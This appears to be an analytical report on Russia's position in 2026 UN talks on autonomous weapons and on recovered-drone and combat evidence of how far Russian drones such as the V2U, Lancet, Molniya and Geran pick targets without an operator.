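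The conference opened five days later, and Russia blocked the adoption of its agenda that morning. The Insider's *США и РФ выступают против ограничений автономного оружия* reports, citing Reuters, that Russian delegates objected to the procedure that let observers from the European Union and NGOs speak. They complained of the EU's "irresponsible behaviour", according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Rússia atrapalha negociação na ONU para regular armas autônomas*, and The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* reports that they accused the EU of politicizing the talks. The president, Julien Thöni, suspended the meeting before noon and was still looking for a solution six hours later. Moscow's representative promised him "full, positive and constructive support", The Straits Times reports.

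Russia's objection held up formal sessions for much of the week, so delegations had to work informally, according to Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026). On the last day, Egypt's delegation protested loudly because several states outside the treaty had been shut out of the negotiations, RBC-Ukraine reports.

Campaigners suggested that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary, diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation was deliberately dragging out the discussions and not acting in good faith, while the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, reports that advocacy groups also blamed the obstruction largely on Russia.

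The Russian Federation's *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации* (2025), a November statement by Vorontsov, argues that the rules of procedure's chapter on non-state participants is vague and gives them no automatic right to speak in formal plenary sessions. He was willing to let them attend, submit papers and speak once each, informally, after states had discussed every agenda item, provided they avoided politics. He argued that this would save time.

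The dispute predates the 2026 conference. In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian diplomat accused Russia of "blackmailing" the whole meeting on autonomous weapons, and the Russian delegate replied that his country was suffering discrimination because of "restrictive measures" (Stars and Stripes, 2022). In November 2023, Russia's objection to observers pushed the CCW's entire annual meeting into informal mode, with the outcome document negotiated behind closed doors. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* calls this unprecedented. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the meeting became informal again a year later, when Russia offered to confirm the rules only if observers accepted restrictions. Reaching Critical Will (2025) suspected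 that such tactics made it so hard to find a delegation willing to chair the 2026 conference.

This history supports part of Russia's account. Vorontsov made his 2025 statement at a conference on explosive remnants of war, which was not about autonomous weapons, so the objection to observers cannot be only a way to stall talks on those weapons. But the 2026 dispute contradicts his argument about saving time, because it used up most of a five-day conference. The same objection had caused the same paralysis in 2023 and 2024, so Russia's diplomats knew what would happen when they raised it again.

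It is less certain how isolated Russia was. NTV's *BM'deki "katil robotlar" zirvesinden sonuç çıkmadı* (2026) reports that many delegates gathered around the Russian representative during a break shortly before midnight on Friday. A diplomat had told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied in effect that nobody was innocent and that other countries stood behind Russia. According to Notizie.it, two EU diplomats named the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel as also resisting binding regulation.

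These accounts are consistent if calling the talks negotiations is treated as separate from promising a treaty. Several governments did not want to promise a treaty but could accept talks described as negotiations. Russia would not accept even that description, and since it was certain to object, the others did not have to.

Russia got most of what Zakharova had asked for, a new mandate with no commitment to negotiate. But it gave some ground by accepting a mandate for the GGE to produce an instrument by 2028. In September its delegate had wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions", and Postnikov had spoken of continuing the dialogue through the review cycle from 2027 to 2031. Russia also has a reason to keep the group going, because the obvious alternative is the General Assembly, where it is heavily outvoted. Its delegate told the preparatory committee that taking the subject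 to any other forum would be counterproductive.

### China's welcome, abstention and reported openness

China's delegate spoke for less than a minute on 8 September. He welcomed the adoption of the GGE report, thanked the chair and said that China supported the continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the CCW. He said he hoped the Review Conference would agree on a mutually acceptable mandate by consensus. He did not say whether an instrument should be legally binding.

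Russia's diplomats hold that the law needs no adaptation, but China supports the continuous development of rules and so evidently thinks the law might need some. China went further in April 2018, when its delegation said that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would not have covered their development, and China has defined these weapons so narrowly that it might have covered very little.

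In November 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine, The Guardian listed China among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to, along with Ukraine, Iran and European members of NATO. Three weeks earlier, China and Iran had both abstained when the First Committee voted to call for negotiations. There are at least two possible explanations. China may have abstained because it wants rules made in the CCW, where it has a veto, and not in the General Assembly. Or it may be expressing support because doing so carries no risk while Russia and the United States are certain to prevent a protocol.

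Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described China's stance to AFP as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China's votes and statements are ambiguous, but they don't prove that the ambiguity is deliberate. Chinese officials may disagree among themselves, or may have put off a decision nobody has yet forced them to make. Either way, China benefits because it avoids the criticism that Russia attracts without having given anything up.

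### Voluntary declarations on military AI

The main series of voluntary declarations has come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China joined about sixty states in endorsing the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The Dutch organizers had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, China attended but did not endorse the more detailed "Blueprint for Action". At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the final document, but China and the United States did not. Russia has endorsed none of the three. Neither Russia nor China has joined the separate political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023.

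Russia was not invited in 2023, so its missing signature that year shows little about its view of the text. In his interview, Postnikov said that the Western concept of "responsible use" rested on subjective criteria that lacked consensus, and that its purpose was to lock in the lead of a narrow group of Western countries. The complaint has some basis, because states outside the drafting group usually see such texts late. Russia has not always rejected voluntary commitments, however. Meduza reports that in 2018 it was ready to approve a political declaration, proposed by France and Germany, on the key role of people in using these weapons. The proposal failed for lack of wider support, at a meeting where 26 of 88 participating states wanted a full ban.

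China signed the vaguest REAIM text and declined the later ones, which were just as voluntary. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a country moving towards accepting rules.

### The Xi–Trump meeting of 19 November 2026

On the fourth day of the Review Conference, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They had agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

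In the American account, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. In the Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Global Times, 2026).

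Bessent described an agreement between two presidents, but Xinhua described something that Xi urged, and Global Times mentions no reply from Trump on the point. Bessent was referring to military action. Xi's sentence is about AI in general and could also refer to a civilian system that escapes its operators. Translation adds to the vagueness, since Rediff has Xi warning of "security risks" where Global Times has "safety risks", and the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

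Rediff presents Bessent's version as what the two men agreed, but one treasury secretary's word in a television interview is not enough to establish that. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that point in their published accounts. The two published versions of Shenzhen share only the idea of human involvement, which China has endorsed since at least 2021, when it asked states in a position paper on military AI to keep weapons under human control.

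Even the American version would restrain little on the battlefield, because "major" has no agreed meaning and a single drone attacking a howitzer is probably not a major military action. The exchange does not appear to have changed either government's position in Geneva. According to RBC-Ukraine, the United States said that the leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but it still declined to support a binding treaty.

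### National strategies and Russia's draft AI law

Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control, but the draft AI law it published in March 2026 exempts defence, so it adds no detail to the principle that Postnikov describes. The European Union's AI Act also leaves out systems made only for military use. The Russian armed forces may have internal rules on when a drone can pick its own target, but other governments cannot read any such rules.

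Russian documents that deal with military AI mostly promote it. CSIS reports that a presidential decree of May 2024 names AI and unmanned systems among the technologies in which Russia wants to be globally competitive. Russia's national AI strategy, updated the same year, concentrates on applying existing models, including to defence. In April 2025 Vladimir Putin told the Military-Industrial Commission that AI would define the future of Russian weapons, and he gave priority to building domestic AI into automated command systems. CSIS calls Russia's approach to regulating AI deliberately soft, emphasising experiment and gradual rules.

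### Reading intent from votes and speeches

A country risks little by voting either way in the General Assembly, but a no vote is a more credible signal than a yes because it draws criticism rather than approval. Russia's four votes against, together with its refusal to accept the verb "negotiate", are good evidence that it wants no new limits. They are not evidence that it has autonomous weapons to protect, since Belarus also voted no in October and Russia held the same position in 2018, before the V2U appeared.

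David Sharp, a military analyst interviewed by The Insider, gave a simpler explanation, saying that states that expect to fight will not give up an advantage and fear an opponent who stays outside the treaty and keeps the weapon. He doubted that China or Iran would comply with a ban even if they signed one. This is a guess about future conduct, which China's votes cannot confirm or refute.

Favourable votes and statements deserve more suspicion. Britain, South Korea and Japan did not vote against the October resolution, but a few weeks later EU diplomats listed all three among the governments resisting binding rules. China's reported readiness for a protocol could be equally unreliable. Diplomats also speak for foreign ministries, while generals decide what to buy, and the PLA does not seek the Geneva delegation's approval for its tenders. As long as Russia objects, China will not have to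 choose whether to accept a protocol. It would have to if Russia ever stopped objecting, most likely in 2028, when the GGE is due to recommend a legal form.

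## Recovered drones: the evidence that Russia's V2U attacks without an operator

Captured drones might show whether Russia already uses weapons that pick their own targets. The strongest claim is about the V2U, a small winged loitering munition. Crews launch it from a catapult, and it can fly for about an hour.

In April 2026, CSIS judged that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, the V2U. It based this on the missing communication parts, the onboard computer and the drones' behaviour in combat. They flew through jamming, appeared to pick targets and moved as a group, which suggests that nobody was steering them. But the missing components and the most striking behaviour come from different versions, months apart, so the findings are less persuasive than if they all described the same drones.

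### The June 2025 disclosure

Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) published its findings on the V2U on 9 June 2025. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025) closely follows the release. HUR said the V2U could use AI to search for and select targets autonomously. It also thought the drone navigated by matching terrain images, partly because its single satellite-navigation receiver suggested that the Russians no longer relied on signals that Ukraine jams.

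According to the same release, a soldier could fly the drone by live video over the mobile phone network. HUR had found a modem on board with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile carrier.

The first official account described a weapon with two modes but did not establish which one Russian crews used. HUR presented target selection as a feature of the drone and listed a computer powerful enough to support it. But a drone that navigates by matching terrain also needs such a computer, so finding one does not show that the software selects targets. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, published the next day, called the autonomous navigation perhaps the most interesting part. It found the targeting harder to assess because nobody outside Russia knew what the drones had been trained to attack.

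A week before the release, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine learning still generally needed some communication with an operator. The V2U that HUR described could fit that account if crews used the video link.

### Radio links and dates

The drones that HUR examined certainly contained a modem, which seems to contradict CSIS's finding that the drones lacked the parts for operator control. Calibre Defence also lists a "radio relay" among the contents, where Interfax-Ukraine lists an "electromagnetic relay" from an Irish company. An electromagnetic relay is an electrically operated switch and transmits nothing. "Radio relay" is probably a mistranslation, or else Calibre's name for the modem.

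Later V2Us had no modem. In September 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who works closely with the Ukrainian military, said that he had come across a third captured V2U without a modem. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* reports his conclusion that the drone no longer had any communication channel. CSIS likewise found modems in V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 but none in those from October and November, though its summary describes the V2U as if every example lacked a link.

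| Date | Event | Modem on board? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Cadets appear with the drone in Kazan | Unknown |
| February 2025 | First known combat use, in the Sumy region | Unknown |
| May 2025 | Reported attack by seven drones on Velykyi Burluk | Likely, not confirmed |
| June–July 2025 | HUR publishes its findings; Ukrainian forces intercept more V2Us | Yes |
| September 2025 | Beskrestnov reports three captured drones | No |
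| October–November 2025 | Ukrainian forces intercept further examples | No |
| January 2026 | Two drones hit an industrial zone in Kharkiv | Unknown |

Sources give different dates for the V2U's arrival mostly because they describe different events. The Long War Journal puts the first known combat use in February 2025, while Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* says it first appeared at the front that spring. Beskrestnov was writing about it by May, so spring is probably when it became common enough to attract attention. Militarnyi's *‘Dronefall’ has reached the latest Russian V2U drones* reports that two Ukrainian brigades shot down the "first" V2Us in June 2025. These were the first for Dronefall, a charity's project to bring down Russian drones. HUR must already have had V2Us to take apart by then.

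### Flying without a link

The evidence is strongest that the V2U can fly without a link, weaker that it chooses its own target, and weakest that it can tell soldiers from civilians.

The evidence that V2Us fly without an operator is good. A drone with no receiver cannot take orders in flight, and there is no control signal to jam. Ukrainian units have had to shoot V2Us down, and the 127th brigade said its interceptor drones destroyed two Kharkiv-bound V2Us in under half an hour, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe. The sample of drones without modems is small, but Beskrestnov and CSIS describe the same change.

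It is less clear why the Russians removed the modem. In his full remarks, which the Ukrainian outlet Telegraf published after a strike on Kharkiv, Beskrestnov said only that earlier drones had carried one "for some purposes". It could have let an operator pilot the drone, or sent back pictures for training the software. The Russians may have removed it because the software no longer needed help, but Ukrainian phone companies' ability to block its SIM card would also have been reason enough.

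A drone that flies without a link may not be choosing its own target, either. Cruise missiles have flown to preset coordinates without a pilot for decades. A soldier could load a V2U with the position of a howitzer that another drone had spotted an hour earlier, and it could dive on that spot without a link. Russia has a suitable scout. *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (Hubina, 2025) describes a version of the V2U that lands by parachute after its mission. A soldier could instead send the attack drone to search a wood for anything resembling a howitzer, and the wreckage would have no modem in either case.

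### Choosing a target

Beskrestnov gives the most detailed account of V2Us choosing their own targets. On 24 May 2025 he reported that seven of them had attacked Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. In his account, they detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle overhead and then dived. Their wings were different colours, which he believed helped them recognize one another.

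CSIS treats this as a documented case in which the drones left a preplanned mission after detecting the vehicles and people. But only the Russian unit knew the plan, so an observer in the village could not tell whether the drones had left it. The attack also came before the first known V2Us without a modem, so an operator could have watched the video, seen the parked cars and ordered the dive. The seven drones could also have flown in a circle because a technician had programmed the same holding pattern into each.

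The group behaviour also has more than one possible explanation. CSIS suggests that the drones coordinate by sight, using the painted wings, but calls this interpretation "inferential". The Long War Journal presumed instead that they communicated by radio, through the mobile network or Wi-Fi. If so, they had a link, and the attack shows much less about what a V2U without a modem can do. The paint may also have had a more ordinary purpose, such as helping the launch crew keep track of its drones.

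CSIS was more cautious about another Russian drone, the Lancet. Its maker had advertised a strike on a Ukrainian naval drone, and CSIS asked Ukrainian specialists about the footage. They thought the flight path looked like a human pilot's. The V2U chapter does not analyse the drones' movements over Velykyi Burluk in this way. It mainly cites HUR, Beskrestnov's posts, online videos and the defence press.

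There is little published evidence of target selection from the period after the modem disappeared. According to RBC-Ukraine, Kharkiv's mayor said two V2Us hit an industrial zone in the city on 1 January 2026 and damaged a utility building. Preset coordinates would have been enough to hit a stationary building. The clearest hardware evidence for autonomy comes from late 2025, and the clearest behavioural evidence from the previous May.

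CSIS may still be right. A drone that nobody can steer is of little use against moving vehicles unless its software can find them, and the Russians kept a capable computer in an expendable weapon. It is fair to say that the V2U can "likely" select a target, but the Velykyi Burluk attack does not prove that it did.

### Readable code in another drone

Recovered software is better evidence than a missing modem, and in August 2026 Ukrainian investigators described software recovered in a different case. On 6 July, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, describes the drone only as small and winged, so these deaths should not be attributed to the V2U.

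The investigators had also examined drones from other attacks, some of which had not exploded. The data on board was not encrypted, so they could look at pictures the drones had taken in flight and work out from the code which kinds of object the software had been trained to attack, including propane tanks. They believe that the Russian military programs in a rough destination, such as a petrol station, and that the software then picks out a propane tank there and steers the drone into it without a pilot.

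*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the recognition code was readable. The headline simplifies the event a little, since the software was apparently aiming for the station and the three people died because the drone missed. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told The New York Times that the Nvidia chips found in the drone were the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI. The code is surely better evidence. Nvidia told the newspaper that the parts were its own but have many uses and are easy to buy from other sellers.

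Tu.no also says that, until then, nobody had documented a fully AI-controlled drone killing civilians, and that both armies had used AI only to hit targets an operator had chosen. Four months earlier, CSIS had claimed more than that for the V2U. The two accounts disagree about whether the earlier V2U reports count as documentation, and the weakness of the Velykyi Burluk evidence somewhat supports Tu.no's stricter view.

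Ukrainian analysts have also read at least some files from V2Us. Beskrestnov said captured drones contained names for several versions, including an attack drone, a scout and a courier, according to the technology site dev.ua. CSIS adds that the V2U "reportedly" runs a widely available neural network for detecting objects. Neither source lists the objects the network was trained to recognize, which is the most important detail here.

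### Civilians and soldiers

HUR's release describes stored photographs of terrain, but some later accounts describe stored pictures of targets instead. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, for example, says that the drone scans for tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. Software could plausibly do this, because few other things look like a howitzer. Calibre Defence pointed out that cars are a harder problem, because soldiers on both sides travel to the front in ordinary ones. A drone would have great difficulty telling a soldier's car from a farmer's without seeing people in uniform get in.

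The Long War Journal offers two explanations for the hits on vehicles in Velykyi Burluk, assuming the vehicles were civilian and the V2U's software chose them. The drone may fail to tell some military targets from civilian ones, or its makers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets. Neither HUR nor CSIS describes any function that would make the drone avoid civilians.

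Alleged V2U attacks on civilians vary a good deal in how well anyone has established them:

- **Velykyi Burluk, May 2025.** Beskrestnov is the source. That V2Us attacked the village is plausible, but that their software picked out a crowd is his interpretation. Calibre Defence calls it an "attempted strike", and neither it nor the Long War Journal gives a casualty figure.
- **Kharkiv, 1 January 2026.** The mayor reported the strike on the industrial zone and said that nobody was hurt. The strike is fairly secure, but its target says little about how the drone chose.
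- **Kharkiv region, to 28 January 2026.** Regional prosecutors knew of 16 V2U strikes, according to the Ukrainian site Racurs. It does not give the victims or the targets.
- **Civilian cars near the front, January 2026.** Gwara Media's *Russians attack Kharkiv oblast with new Italmas drones 3 times in 2026* (2026) cites the regional police, who said that Russian forces were attacking cars with AI drones. The report does not name the V2U.

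Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, has also listed V2U-type drones among those hitting Kharkiv, according to Euromaidan Press' *German, Japanese, Swiss, American, Taiwanese, British — all 2025-made parts*.

A strike on civilians does not by itself show that a machine picked the target. ZMINA's *Ukraine investigates over 16,000 Russian drone strikes on civilians* (2026) reports that short-range drones have killed 967 people in the cases under investigation. If Tu.no is right that the July deaths were the first of their kind on record, Russian operators chose the targets in nearly all of those attacks.

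### The limits of wreckage

Wreckage is good evidence of what a drone carries. Engineers can test whether it has a receiver, read surviving files and trace components to their makers. HUR published details of two Russian and two Chinese companies involved in supplying and assembling parts for the V2U. By comparing enough recovered drones, engineers can also see design changes, as they did with the modem.

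A recovered drone cannot show what a commander told the crew unless its mission file survived and somebody published it. Error rates cannot be calculated from recovered drones either, because a drone that hits its target usually destroys itself. Analysts mostly see those that crashed, failed to explode or were brought down by interceptors, a sample that leaves out most successful strikes.

How often Russia uses the V2U is also uncertain. In May 2025 Beskrestnov estimated 30 to 50 V2U flights a day, or roughly 900 to 1,500 a month. The prosecutors' 16 strikes cover one region and only the cases they knew about, so both figures could be right. Beskrestnov thought the Russians were using the flights to train the software. Calibre Defence noted that this would work only if they recovered the drones or received their data, and there is no obvious way to do either with a V2U that has no modem or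 parachute.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which wants tighter sanctions on components and more help from its allies. But HUR disclosed the modem, even though it weakened the agency's own headline claim. Ukrainian air defences also need accurate information about what they face. The New York Times photographed the Zaporizhzhia drone and its computing module, which gives that case some outside confirmation.

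Repetition can make the V2U case look better supported than it is. The OECD entry *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* lists six Ukrainian articles from 23 to 27 September 2025, when the press was reporting Beskrestnov's remarks about the missing modem. He also mentioned drones attacking people at a market, probably in Velykyi Burluk. The entry's AI-generated summary turned this into attacks on groups of people "including at markets". Someone who counted the articles might mistake one man's account for six. Ukraine could support the claim better by letting foreign engineers copy the files from a V2U that has no modem.

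## Combat reports and production: how widely Russia uses AI guidance

The V2U is one of many Russian drones, and the better-known attack models mostly use AI for simpler tasks. Software keeps them on course when Ukraine jams satellite signals, or tracks a target that a soldier has already marked.

### The Lancet and the first target locks

ZALA Aero, a drone maker linked to the Kalashnikov arms group, builds the Lancet, a loitering munition that costs about $50,000. Russian forces began using machine vision with the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). In footage of a strike on a rocket launcher near Toretsk on 18 October, probably in 2023, the operator kept the launcher inside a large square on the screen. A green border then appeared around it with the message "target acquired", and the crosshair stayed on the launcher until impact. Russian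 Telegram channels called this autonomous target identification. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered "Lancet" drone* describes it as image tracking that still relied on the operator.

The Lancet's target lock was unreliable at first. In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other clips showed Lancets striking artillery and rocket launchers, but ISW saw none attacking a camouflaged target. The failure rate can't be calculated from these clips because their publishers choose which ones to show.

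ZALA has reportedly improved the Lancet since then. CSIS describes better sensors for poor visibility and neural networks retrained on more and better data, which are said to let the drone aim for a vehicle's weak points. Many of these claims come from the manufacturer. An interview with a Lancet operator provides more useful evidence. He said he can switch on a feature called "Ira" during the final approach and that it "takes over and does the job". CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software ZALA offers on civilian drones for spotting wildfires, floods and faults at energy sites. The match suggests that the Lancet's AI came from ZALA's civilian business.

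A person still chooses what the Lancet attacks. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, the crew there selects a target, and the Lancet receives the target's coordinates and picture. Russian units have used the Lancet in combat as an AI-enabled weapon for about three years, but nothing published shows that it is a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS).

### Fibre-optic drones

While machine vision was still maturing, Russian developers also built drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. ISW dates their impact to mid-2024 and attributes it partly to their simplicity, which made them easy to mass-produce. The most successful answer to jamming in that period thus involved no autonomy, since a pilot steers a fibre-optic drone all the way to the target.

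The cable's weight reduces range and payload, so AI guidance keeps an advantage on longer flights. That gave Russia a reason to develop both cable and AI guidance.

### The Molniya: volunteers first, then the state

Civilian engineers and volunteers developed the Molniya ("Lightning"), a small winged attack drone, in garage workshops, using foam, plywood and commercial electronics. It reached the front by May 2024. The first version reportedly cost about $300 and flew 30 to 40 kilometres, and the twin-engined Molniya-2 can fly 80. Russian military bloggers cited by CSIS say that after the drone proved effective, the government paid to expand production and a company called Sudoplatov took charge of it.

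After the operator locks onto a target, the Molniya's basic homing software follows whatever stands out by contrast and movement, so it cannot tell a howitzer from a lorry. But CSIS reports that every version in mass production now has the software as standard, and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. This is the best evidence that AI guidance has become ordinary equipment in at least part of Russia's drone force.

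According to CSIS, the state lets many groups experiment and then finances what works at the front. The defence ministry took a similar approach to personnel when it set up the Rubicon drone centre in August 2024 and absorbed volunteer units into it. A year later Kalashnikov joined Project Archangel, a volunteer training network, to pick independent developers' designs for larger production. The pattern is plausible, but CSIS also reports that there were hundreds of garage projects like the Molniya, and studying the one that succeeded does not show how often the state chooses well.

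ISW had expected central control to do more harm. In June 2025 it reported that the Kremlin was keeping volunteers away from the front and restricting their crowdfunding, which could slow the work they had pioneered. It also said that the ministry had set up a drone centre in late 2023 at the base of the Sudoplatov volunteer battalion, and that the centre reportedly made cheap drones that Ukraine could easily jam. If the company that later produced the Molniya grew out of that centre, as its name suggests, its products evidently improved.

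The Tyuvik, a light attack drone, is much less well documented. Its developers presented and tested it in June 2024 and announced serial production in mid-May 2025. They say an operator chooses the target and the drone then strikes without a link, navigating by stored maps and image recognition. ISW reports these claims but names no unit that has received the drone. A company may announce serial production in the hope of winning an order, so the public evidence shows only that the drone has been demonstrated.

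Ukraine says that Russia has been testing a different kind of Molniya over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. One of these drones killed three people there on 6 July, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. In the drones they examined, investigators found cameras and Jetson Orin modules, small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The ordinary Molniya follows a shape that an operator has marked, while the code in these drones listed types of object to attack.

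The New York Times photographed modules in the wreckage of two drones, but its article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation. Sources also disagree about the extent of Russia's use. Three days before the strike, the Ukrainian site DSnews.ua reported Beskrestnov's claim that Russia had begun using an autonomous Molniya at Zaporizhzhia on a mass scale, but The Insider calls the targeting system experimental. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an army can test a weapon by launching it in large numbers.

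Cost may determine how widely Russia uses this version. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* gives the starting price of a Jetson Orin as $249, which is nearly the total cost of the first Molniya but would add almost nothing to the price of a Lancet.

### Geran drones with cameras

The Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, a long-range drone that explodes on reaching its target. Iran supplied the first ones and helped Russia set up its own production. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system to 19 June 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that within weeks a Ukrainian general said a Jetson Orin module powered object recognition in this model, the MS001. But a person could also watch and steer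 the drone through its camera and radio link, so the MS001's equipment does not show who chose its targets.

By late 2026 the better-documented use of cameras on Gerans was navigation. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports Beskrestnov's warning that the drones now match terrain images. HUR then described the system in a new version of the jet-powered Geran-4, which Russia began using in the autumn. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR publishes data on new modification of Russian Geran-4 UAVs*, a system called Susanin matches the images from launch to target. New Geran-5s carry a similar system.

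Ukraine could exploit a weakness in this kind of navigation, for which lit roads are presumably good landmarks at night. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, cites an adviser to Ukraine's president who said that mass night attacks by camera-guided drones might force the country to turn off lights again, above all on roads and highways.

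Military analyst Oleg Katkov goes further. He told 24 Канал (*Ориентируются без GPS и атакуют гражданские объекты*) that the Geran-4 and Geran-5 search a set area for objects that match a database and attack them without an operator. He also said that Russia trains the software to recognize cars and city transport, which in his view explains hits in central Kyiv. Frontliner also reports, without naming a source, that the Geran-4 finds and strikes targets on its own.

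HUR's description deserves more weight because the agency examines the components and has little reason to make a Russian weapon sound less dangerous. A drone that follows stored images to a bridge is not selecting its own target. Hits on streets and cars may also have more ordinary causes, such as navigation errors. According to the Ukrainian site OBOZ.UA, Beskrestnov himself said that Russia was attacking Kyiv practically blind with autonomous Shahed guidance.

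HUR's account may not cover every Geran. Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who helps command Ukraine's air defences, says that Geran-4s use machine vision to recognize and track targets, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. The article gives the example of a jet-powered drone that hit a locomotive in the Odesa region in late September, killing two railway workers. If the train was moving, stored coordinates would not have been enough to hit it, so either software recognized the locomotive or a person steered the drone by video. Cherevashenko also says that the extent of Russia's AI use is difficult to assess.

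Rob Lee, a specialist on the Russian military at the US Foreign Policy Research Institute, said in early December 2026 that some of Russia's AI-equipped drones work fully autonomously and others combine remote and automated control, OBOZ.UA reported. He said that the recognition software often mistakes harmless objects for targets and that nobody should use it without human involvement.

Lee identified the unit as Russia's 50th unmanned systems brigade, known as Varyag, and said it attacks Zaporizhzhia with AI-equipped Molniyas and Kyiv with Gerans. Use by a named brigade suggests fielding rather than a trial. But neither OBOZ.UA nor UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), which cites the BBC, explains how Lee knows which drones work alone or how many of them the brigade has.

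### Kronshtadt's swarms

Kronshtadt, a private company that makes large reconnaissance and strike drones, advertised far more than ZALA but delivered far less. In 2021 it presented the Grom, an unmanned combat aircraft that would direct up to ten small drones. An operator would plan the mission and designate targets, and the drones would exchange data, reassign tasks and replace one another during the flight, which would make them a swarm in the strict sense. Kronshtadt called these small drones Molniya too, but the volunteers' drone of that name appeared only three years later.

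In 2023 Kronshtadt announced that it would develop swarm software with another manufacturer. CSIS interprets this as a sign that the company's own efforts had failed. At the Army-2024 arms show, the company presented only an updated Grom airframe. CSIS found no verifiable evidence that anyone had fielded such a swarm, and its contacts in the Ukrainian military could not confirm one.

Russia has been willing to send experimental weapons into combat, so somebody would probably have tried the swarm software in Ukraine if it had worked even partly. The lack of combat reports of its use is therefore some evidence that it did not work. This reasoning would not apply to a country at peace.

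Kronshtadt's Orion flies in the war, but Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot it down. Specialists who examined the wreckage found a conventional remotely piloted aircraft without the advanced computers that onboard AI usually needs. By August 2025, industry observers described Kronshtadt as close to bankruptcy.

The V2U, operating in groups of six or seven, is the closest thing to a swarm that observers have reported in combat. Frontliner describes coordination among "dozens", but CSIS's account of the drone does not include that number.

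The table places each system on the six-stage scale.

| System | What the software does | Who picks the target | Stage that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Holds a marked target in the final approach | Operator | Combat use since 2023 |
| Standard Molniya | Holds a marked target by contrast and movement | Operator | Combat use, in the thousands by September 2025 |
| Molniya with Jetson computer | Looks for types of object near a set destination | Probably the software | Combat use since about May 2026; fielding rests mainly on Lee |
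| Shahed MS001 | Recognizes objects, according to a Ukrainian general | Unclear | Combat use since June 2025 |
| Geran-4 and Geran-5 | Match the ground with stored images | Planners, on HUR's account; disputed | Combat use since autumn 2026 for the newest versions |
| Tyuvik | Holds a marked target | Operator, according to its developers | Demonstration; developers claim serial production |
| Kronshtadt's swarms | Divide tasks among drones | Operator, in the company's plan | Concept |

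### ISW in 2025 and CSIS in 2026

In June 2025 ISW concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. In April 2026 CSIS called the Molniya's homing software an AI capability "deployed at scale". These findings conflict less than they appear to, since ISW cited two earlier CSIS papers, among other sources, for its conclusion.

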